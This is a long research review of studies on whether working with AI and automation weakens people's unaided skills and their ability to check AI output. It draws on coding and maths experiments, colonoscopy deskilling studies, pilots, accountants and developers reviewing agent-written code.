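In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average and the others scored 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. This gap is 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people per group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

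The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose faults in code. These questions come closest to what a reviewer does, since a programmer checking AI-written code has to notice when it is wrong. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this practice explains the gap. Bainbridge similarly worried that automation would deprive plant operators of practice.

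The debugging result is tentative. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break the scores down this way, and a quiz score doesn't measure how often someone would reject correct code.

They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
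| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 69 percent, about the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't show that asking questions protects people from the harm. Those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling already and might have scored badly without it too.

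### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics lessons

A school experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decided what kind of help each student got. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the experiment covered about fifty classes in three grades and ran for four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, others used a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI.

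Students with the open chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without AI, then 17 percent lower on an exam they took alone. Students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same as the group without AI on the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. A manager who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI could similarly overestimate how much they have learned.

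The experiment is good evidence that the form of help matters, since both groups used the same underlying model. It is weaker evidence that the tutor was harmless, because the researchers detected no loss but could have missed a small one. The tutor group did much better during practice but not detectably better on the exam.

### Giving up sooner

A person who has just lost an AI assistant may do worse because they learned less or because they don't try as hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for both effects in three online trials with 1,222 American adults. People worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, the researchers had given the AI the solutions in advance, so a user could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The researchers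 then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and mistakes did not affect their pay.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% | 11% |
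| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions trial probably overestimated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but a person with AI could solve three without understanding fractions. The trial kept 97 percent of the AI group and only 74 percent of the others, so it removed many more weak performers from the group without AI. In the repeat, people had to pass a short test before anyone saw the AI. The difference in scores fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

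The effect was still in the same direction in all three trials, after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. If it carries over to review, it would matter because reviewers who give up on a difficult check usually let the output through, even if they would have found the error with another ten minutes of work. But the participants had little reason to persist with fractions because they were paid a flat fee, and a professional might behave differently. The researchers tested participants immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

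In the repeated trial, 61 percent of AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the 77 percent in the group that never had AI. People who were offered AI but reported not using it solved 89 percent. Not using AI is very unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same kind of difference may explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

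### People who did better after using AI

Other people have kept some of what they gained from AI. In the best-known case, a company's customer-support staff used software that suggested replies. The software had learned from successful conversations, so it passed the methods of the best staff on to newer and less skilled colleagues, who benefited most. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during outages, people who had been using the software continued to outperform those who never had.

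The timing suggests that the staff had learned something. After a month with the software, they handled chats only slightly faster during an outage than before they had it. After three months, the gain was larger. The improvement appeared among people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, not among those who mostly ignored them. A person who tries a suggested reply sees how the customer responds, feedback that the fraction solvers could not get from copying an answer.

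However, the outages were not randomly assigned. They were rare, lasted from minutes to hours, and may have coincided with unusual conversations. The estimates are also imprecise, and the researchers could measure only how long each chat took. Shorter chats are not necessarily better, and chat length does not measure whether staff would notice a wrong suggestion.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran an experiment with 211 American undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

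Part of the immediate gain may be due to cheating. Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules on that test more often, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for about a third of the gain. The later result is more convincing, and by then the students' unaided essays were also clearer and more relevant. In an October 2026 revision, Contractor and Reyes report that the gain after a week was smaller than the immediate one, and that it lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The students again chose how to use AI. In the July figures, the two groups' gains on the later test were 0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect.

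The trial closest to a reviewer's work is *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), in which people diagnosed cancer from scans. One group had full AI help on the first 15 cases and then lost it. On the later cases, its accuracy was 87.7 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for people who had never had AI help, so it made about 45 percent fewer mistakes. The share of cancers it caught rose by 10.3 points and the share of its cancer diagnoses that were correct rose by 7.8 points, so the group had probably become better at recognising cancer rather than just quicker to suspect it.

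Contractor and Reyes collected 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and also found a gain from AI, averaging 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates include a loss of 0.19 for the Turkish students with the open chatbot. Many of the gains came from AI that researchers had set up as a coach, so the average doesn't predict what happens when an employer hands out an ordinary chatbot. But it does rule out the view that using AI generally prevents people from learning.

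Some studies found neither harm nor benefit after the AI was withdrawn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference afterwards.

### Why some people learned and others didn't

The most obvious explanation is that people learn from hints but not from answers. The Turkish experiment supports this, but the cancer experiment complicates it, because people there learned more when they received more help. A third group in that trial saw only highlighted nodules and an estimated probability of cancer. Its later accuracy was 82.4 percent, higher than with no AI but lower than the 87.7 percent for people who had received full help, which included the features behind each diagnosis.

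The two results are consistent if the effect of AI help depends on whether people study it. Someone who sees a scan, the diagnosis and the features that support it has a worked example to learn from, and still has to look at the next scan. A student who copies the solution to an equation can finish the exercise without reading the solution. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it directly. Fan counts three trials that randomly assigned the kind of help and none that randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves.

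In one of those three, 968 adults practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. The adults did the practice themselves, and the AI gave feedback that would otherwise have taken a teacher's time. But making people do all the work themselves is not always better. In another trial, with 329 students, direct suggestions roughly tripled the odds that students revised their work, compared with questions that only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

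Learning also depends on how long people spend on a task. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about as long on the assignment with AI as without it. With AI, they wrote less and used the time to read and search for information. But they were in a laboratory with little else to do. People with deadlines or other things to do may use AI to finish sooner, so they could learn less overall even if they learn more per minute.

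Observational data suggest that using AI can weaken people's unaided performance over time. The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 students whose average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes after they started using AI. Six months later, their homework scores were up 18 percent and their closed-book exam scores were down 20 percent. The full decline in university and high-school entrance exam scores took about two years to appear. The students self-reported when they had started using AI, and the comparison assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. The study is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but a one-hour trial could not detect a loss that takes two years to develop.

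*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial learning platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems AI could easily solve, and Fan reports that they later remembered less on supervised tests, while their unsupervised scores rose.

The cancer and customer-support results suggest that people can learn a good deal from an AI that is working, contrary to the assumption in Singh, Ghosh and Dai's economic model that workers learn only when the AI fails. But the results for programmers who had the AI write everything suggest that people can also learn very little from it. An employer therefore can't treat the value of a correct output as fixed, because it depends on what the reviewer has to do with that output.

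### From learners to experienced reviewers

Most of the people in these studies were learning something new, so the results apply most directly to trainees. They give some support to the "missing junior loop", since even an hour of practice with AI can leave people behind those who practised without it. It is not known whether such gaps would close over a five-year apprenticeship or widen as each topic builds on the last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions a study over several weeks in which people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week, while their accuracy before each session didn't detectably change. That looks more like a growing short-term effect than a lasting loss.

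More than half of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average. The groups were small, but the result makes sense because even experienced programmers have to learn a library that is new to them. A senior reviewer in a fast-changing field could similarly keep their old knowledge but fail to learn what they need to check current AI output.

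An afternoon of using AI won't make a radiologist with 15 years of practice forget how to read a scan, so a short trial that finds no decline in established skill would not be reassuring. Evidence on whether such skill declines has to come from professionals who have worked with AI for longer, such as the colonoscopy doctors whose unaided detection fell after AI was introduced.

AI can also make experienced people's work worse while they are still using it. In a randomised experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI suggestions raised customer ratings most for the customer-service agents who started with the lowest ratings. Ratings fell for the top fifth, and their customers were more likely to come back with the same problem. The best agents may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better answers themselves. The experiment didn't test these agents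 without AI, so it can't show whether they could still have written those answers. If they could, removing the suggestions would solve the problem immediately, whereas lost skill would take time to rebuild.

None of these trials asked people to review AI output with planted errors after a period of working with or without AI. The debugging questions and the cancer scans come closest, but finding a bug in a quiz or a tumour on a scan differs from doubting someone else's finished answer. A trial for reviewers could randomly assign experienced staff either to approve AI drafts or to do the work by hand for several months, and measure their detection and false-alarm rates before and after. Employers would have to give up some of the AI's output during the trial, which may be why most of the available evidence on experienced professionals comes from observing workplaces as they adopted AI.

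## Professionals' unaided performance before and after automation

Colonoscopy provides the best evidence on whether experienced professionals do worse alone after working with AI. An endoscopist passes a camera through the colon to look for small growths called polyps and removes any that could be dangerous, mainly adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. Many clinics already tracked each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

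Unlike the detection rate used so far, this rate is measured without knowing how many patients had an adenoma. If 40 percent did, a doctor who finds adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients has caught 71 percent of the cases, and a doctor who finds them in 22.4 percent has caught 56 percent. But the rate would also drop to 22.4 percent if the doctor still caught 71 percent of cases and only 31.5 percent of patients had an adenoma. A fall in the rate can therefore mean that the doctor is missing a larger share of cases or that fewer patients have adenomas. The rate also leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to calculate d′.

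Nearly all the evidence on experienced professionals, in clinics and elsewhere, is about how well they do a task themselves rather than how well they review AI output. The two skills are related, because a doctor who has trouble finding adenomas alone is unlikely to notice one that the software left unmarked. Unaided performance is weaker evidence of whether a doctor can reject a false mark, because the mark already shows where to look.

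### Three studies of colonoscopy

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the AI software in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to allow for doctors getting used to the software.

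Two other teams looked for the same effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had the software in half its examination rooms. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it.

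| Study | Design | Exposure to AI | Measure | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced doctors, 1,443 unaided procedures over six months | AI on some days, off on others | Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% before, 22.4% after |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | One centre, 4,712 matched patients over three years | AI in half of the rooms | Adenoma detection over time | No decline |
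| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 13 doctors, 5,013 procedures in three phases | AI for one phase, then removed | Patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more found | Experienced doctors: 28.3% before, 27.2% after |

The Polish study received by far the most attention. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cited it as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but other things besides the doctors' skill also changed that winter.

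### What else changed in Poland

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the four centres room to take many patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, of which 648 were without AI. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier.

Adjusting for the patients' recorded characteristics hardly changed the result. But the adjustment split age into only two groups, under 60 and older, and the centres had not recorded the reason for the examination for 35 percent of patients examined without AI before its introduction and 40 percent afterwards. In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks unmeasured differences probably remain.

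The results from days with AI are the best reason to suspect that patients or working conditions had changed. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with the software on, compared with 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors whose skill had not declined would have found adenomas in about 21 percent of these later patients without it. The rate on later days without the software was 22.4 percent, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain the entire decline. This calculation is rough, because the software may have helped less than it did in the trial, and the doctors may have become less careful on both kinds of day.

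Seasonal variation is also hard to rule out. All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other, and the study had no centres without AI to show whether detection would have changed that winter without it.

The decline was also very uneven. Detection at one centre fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent. Without that centre, the overall fall is 4.5 percentage points, and the interval just includes zero. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, but the difference between these declines could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the centres with the highest rates may have fallen back towards the average, as unusually good results tend to do. Still, detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

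### Lost skill or less careful searching

Even if the software caused the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 648 unaided colonoscopies after the software arrived, compared with 795 before, and the 648 excludes any among the first 100 procedures at each centre. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors, who had 27.6 years of experience on average, were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, so ordinary changes in skill can't explain the decline. For the same reason, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas.

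The doctors may instead have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when the software was running. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov take that experiment as a sign that doctors wait for a mark to appear rather than searching systematically.

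Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable explanation. They suggest that doctors with reliable software may spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing hidden parts of the colon or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if doctors can no longer cope when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off.

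Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon would have helped test these explanations, but Budzyń and colleagues had none. In their reply to the letters, they describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

If the doctors were only paying less attention, a reminder or a minimum inspection time might restore their detection on days without AI.

### How far the Norwegian study disagrees

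Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had permanently lost access to the software, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen's team suggests that the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that disappears once AI is removed. This would make sense if the Polish doctors were paying less attention, since doctors who no longer have the software have good reason to search carefully again. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies, so they did not come from rival teams.

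The six experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 procedures with AI before losing access to it. If lacking unaided practice for a few months were harmful, the harm should have been at least as clear in Norway as in Poland. But the software made no measurable difference to these doctors even while they used it. They found polyps of 5 mm or more in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 26.7 percent with it. Doctors who paid little attention to the software would have lost little when it was removed, so the study is a fairly weak test of how losing AI affects doctors who have come to depend on it.

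The two results also conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. If unaided doctors start at a detection rate of 28 percent, a fall to between about 23 and 26 percent would be compatible with both studies.

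Two effects can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the estimates directly. The Norwegian odds ratio is about 1.35 times the Polish one, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.86. The effects in the two studies may well differ, but chance could also explain the difference.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish study measured detection of adenomas, which a pathologist has to confirm, while the Norwegian measure counts any polyp the doctor judges to be at least 5 mm across. A doctor who overestimates sizes will score higher on the Norwegian measure without finding more polyps. That measure also ignores smaller polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors got worse at finding. The Polish doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy both before and after the software arrived. That average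 is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction, so the study can't rule out a serious decline in finding advanced adenomas.

Changes in the mix of patients probably had a small effect in Norway. Patients under surveillance because of earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4 percent of the experienced doctors' patients before AI to 8.0 percent after. About half of such patients had a polyp of 5 mm or more, so their smaller share alone would lower the overall rate by about 0.8 percentage points, most of the observed fall of 1.1.

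With so few doctors, individual differences matter a lot. Three of the six experienced doctors did better after AI and three did worse. One doctor's rate rose from 14.3 to 27.7 percent, but the later figure comes from only 47 procedures.

The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the software. Afterwards they were at 36.3 percent, but almost none of the gain over their starting rate remained once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven had relatively low rates to begin with and did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better results for doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six endoscopists.

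### The Japanese study and its critics

The Japanese study ran from January 2021 to December 2023, much longer than the Polish one. The same doctors worked in rooms with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues kept a running total of how the doctors' results compared with expectations, a method that can reveal gradual change. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before its introduction did increasingly well, and the others showed no significant change.

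This is good evidence against a steady decline, but it doesn't show that the software did no harm. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Okumura and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and they excluded about 70 percent of colonoscopy patients before matching the rest.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found more serious lesions in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could hold steady or rise while they got worse at finding serious lesions.

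Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* gives figures for high-grade adenomas, which have the most abnormal cells, of 4.6 percent without AI and 3.0 percent with it. For invasive cancers, the figures are 1.8 and 0.7 percent. These percentages match the underlying counts only if they are shares of all lesions found, about 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it. Finding more small growths lowers the share of serious ones even if doctors miss no serious growths.

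The two groups had 2,356 patients each, so the counts are a fairer comparison. Doctors found almost the same number of high-grade adenomas without AI (79) as with it (72). The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. Okumura and colleagues respond that these cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so a doctor should hardly need software to see them. They think the groups probably differed in some way the matching missed. That is plausible, but it would also mean the matching can't be fully trusted on other questions, including whether unaided detection got worse.

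### Whether patients still gain overall

A hospital could accept some loss of unaided performance if AI improved detection enough when it was in use. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. In the study, which covers about 334,000 colonoscopies, the US Veterans Health Administration randomly chose facilities to receive detection software while others continued without it.

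| Facilities | Adenoma detection before | Adenoma detection after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with AI available | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| 97 without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

This result helps to answer a question that Budzyń and colleagues raised about earlier trials. If doctors who use AI do worse without it, a trial that compares their aided and unaided work will exaggerate the benefit of AI. In Poland, AI looked helpful compared with unaided work in the same months (25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without), but not compared with the period before AI was introduced. The American control facilities did not have the software, so it could not have made their doctors worse, and the equipped facilities still gained about five points relative to them. The gain was in adenomas, with no detectable change in other lesions.

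Suppose, combining the Polish and American figures, that AI raises detection by 4.9 points when it is available, and that doctors used to working with it do 6.0 points worse than before without it. Patients would then be worse off on average only if the software were unavailable in more than about 45 percent of procedures. The true figure for any hospital could be very different, but ordinary outages are far rarer than that, though patients examined during one would still be worse off.

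Dominitz and colleagues conclude that the effect on skill is still unknown. Comparing unaided procedures at the equipped facilities with those at the control facilities would be a much better test than the Polish comparison, because it would separate the effect of AI from changes that affected every facility. The equipped facilities would have to choose which procedures to do without AI by a method unrelated to the patient, such as a random schedule.

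The benefit of AI may also depend on how long the doctor has been working that day. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's daily schedule.

| Place in the day | Adenoma detection with AI | Adenoma detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First three procedures | 49.9% | 39.4% |
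| Later procedures | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The Montreal team suggests that doctors tire of the alerts and respond to them less. General tiredness is a less likely explanation because it should also have reduced unaided detection, although the figure for later unaided procedures is uncertain by about eight points either way. Patients seen later in the day may also have differed from those seen earlier. If the team is right, doctors' responses to AI can change within hours, far faster than anyone loses a skill. A whole-day average would then overstate how much the software helps patients in the afternoon.

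### Airline pilots

Research on older automation covers much longer periods than the colonoscopy studies. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical control skills to fade with disuse. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike and "tend to stick around" once learned well, whereas cognitive skills require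 people to stop and think.

Reviewing a legal report or a piece of code depends almost entirely on cognitive skill, so the pilots' experience gives more reason to worry about reviewers than about people who work with their hands. Gan and Gan cite research from 1998 that also found, more generally, that cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones when people stopped using them.

Attention seems to matter for pilots too. AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, reported that pilots who relied heavily on automation and let their thoughts drift were more likely to have rusty cognitive skills. Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may get some mental practice, as reviewers might by working through an AI's reasoning. But pilots who already find navigation difficult may also be more inclined to leave it to the computer and think about something else.

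Casner and colleagues tested these pilots only once, so they could not measure how much skill any of them had lost. A study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), which Gan and Gan describe, has the same limitation but a larger sample of 126 randomly selected pilots. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precise landing approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. So hand control may also suffer without practice when the task demands enough precision.

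In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite this study as showing that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. That claim goes further than the evidence, since pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. The result still gives employers a good reason to consider a senior reviewer's recent work as well as their years of service. Aviation regulators already require some recent practice.

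### Accountants who lost their software

The case closest to ordinary office work comes from a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, its accountants had used specialised software to manage fixed assets, the equipment and other property that a company keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its useful life, so they might record €2,000 a year for a €10,000 machine that should last five years. The calculations get much more complicated with thousands of assets and detailed tax rules.

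In 2015 the company replaced this software with a general accounting system that did not automate the work. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, later interviewed 16 people at the company and its former software supplier. The accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets and found they had lost some of the expertise this required. An accountant can be legally responsible for errors in a tax report, but they were unsure of the procedures and thought they were likely to make mistakes.

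Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing what something is from knowing how to do it. An accountant may remember what it means to write off an asset but no longer know how to do it. This loss is easy to miss in conversation because the accountant can still explain the purpose of the work. It also makes review harder, because someone who can't work out a figure by hand has trouble telling whether the software got it right.

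The evidence comes from interviews rather than tests. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the discontinued software, and only two of them worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had measured their skills before the company automated the work. They were also unhappy about the extra manual labour, and some of their difficulty may have come from learning a new system. The case is a convincing example of how skill can fade unnoticed, but it can't show how common this is.

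Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review earlier research on similar software, which had mixed results. Some studies found that auditors who relied on decision aids for a long time knew less about their work. Another found that software for running a whole company did not deskill employees. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that knowledge is more likely to fade when software takes over manual work without giving people mental work in its place. This resembles the experiments with learners, where the result depended on what people did with the AI's answers.

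In a later analysis, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe how skill loss can reinforce itself. As people rely more on automation, they and their employer become complacent. They then pay less attention to what the system is doing, do less to maintain their competence and assess its output less carefully. This is one of the few studies of long-term automation to consider directly how people check output, although it does not measure how many errors the accountants missed.

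Skills can erode for years without workers or managers noticing, because the software keeps producing the right figures. The Finnish company noticed the loss only after the software was gone.

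## Surveys, interviews and recorded failures of review at work

The Finnish accountants' loss of skill became known only because researchers interviewed people at the company. Interviews and surveys can show how people review AI output from day to day and what they believe about it. Records of failures add cases where someone noticed an error after a reviewer had let it through. None of these sources can give a detection rate, because nobody records the errors that everyone missed, and few people record the checks that worked. If courts found 100 invented citations in a year, their records would look the same whether lawyers had received 200 from their software and caught half, or received 10,000 and caught 99 percent.

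### Trust in the AI and confidence in one's own skill

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real examples of that use. For each one, they answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically, and rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

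People reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59 percent. They reported it less often when they had more confidence in the AI and more often when they had more confidence in themselves. People confident in their own skills also tended to find that evaluating and applying the AI's answers took more effort.

The survey's measures of confidence and critical thinking are both self-reports. Confidence can differ from competence, as it did among the medical students who had read misleading explanations. The survey also can't show whether confidence or checking came first, since someone who checks often and finds mistakes will lose confidence in the AI. The researchers didn't know whether the AI's output was right, so some of the people who checked less may have sensibly trusted it with easy tasks. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM,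 Lee said only that it was "plausible" that high confidence in AI could lower perceived effort.

In their written descriptions of their critical thinking, 114 people mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources, but only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. People's reasons for not thinking critically included not seeing a need to, having too little time, and not knowing the subject well enough to improve the answer.

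### More drafts than experts can read

Most people in that survey were checking output they had requested themselves. In other workplaces, one person prompts the AI and sends the draft to an expert. Tate and Yang describe this arrangement in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, drawing on an industry panel in New Zealand and conversations with organisations. The person drafting a document used to do about 80 percent of the work but now does less than 20 percent, leaving the rest to the reviewer. Someone who knows little about a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Some reviewers let material through because they can't keep up.

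These percentages don't show that each report takes longer to review. Suppose a drafter used to spend 40 hours on a report and the reviewer 10. If the drafter now spends half an hour, the reviewer's share of the total time passes 80 percent once the review takes more than two hours. Reviewers could spend less time on each report than before and still be overwhelmed because many more reports arrive.

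Tate and Yang also found burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among experts at the organisations they spoke with, while junior colleagues were losing their jobs or not getting hired. They warn that employers may replace experts who resign with junior staff who trust the AI more and approve its work quickly. This would worsen the missing junior loop, because the profession would lose experienced reviewers as well as the people training to succeed them. But Tate and Yang don't say how often this happens, how many people they spoke with or how they chose them. Their account helps explain how review can break down, but the percentages are rough descriptions rather than measurements.

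### Developers reviewing code they did not write

Software developers face a similar increase in volume. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents (AI systems that write code and take actions such as running commands). To read all of it in a 40-hour week, the practitioner would have to read 250 to 500 lines an hour and do nothing else.

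Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers found it hard to review code they had not written. One spent quite a bit of time working out how the code worked in order to make a very small change, such as to a font size. When developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Some saved time by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or by assuming that the agent had followed a plan they had approved.

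Most of these developers had at least seven years of programming experience, so they had plenty of domain competence. But they lacked knowledge of the particular program, which they would normally have gained by writing it. In the *Hedwig* (2026) survey, 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review. Developers can lack this understanding without any deskilling, because their general ability to program may be as good as ever.

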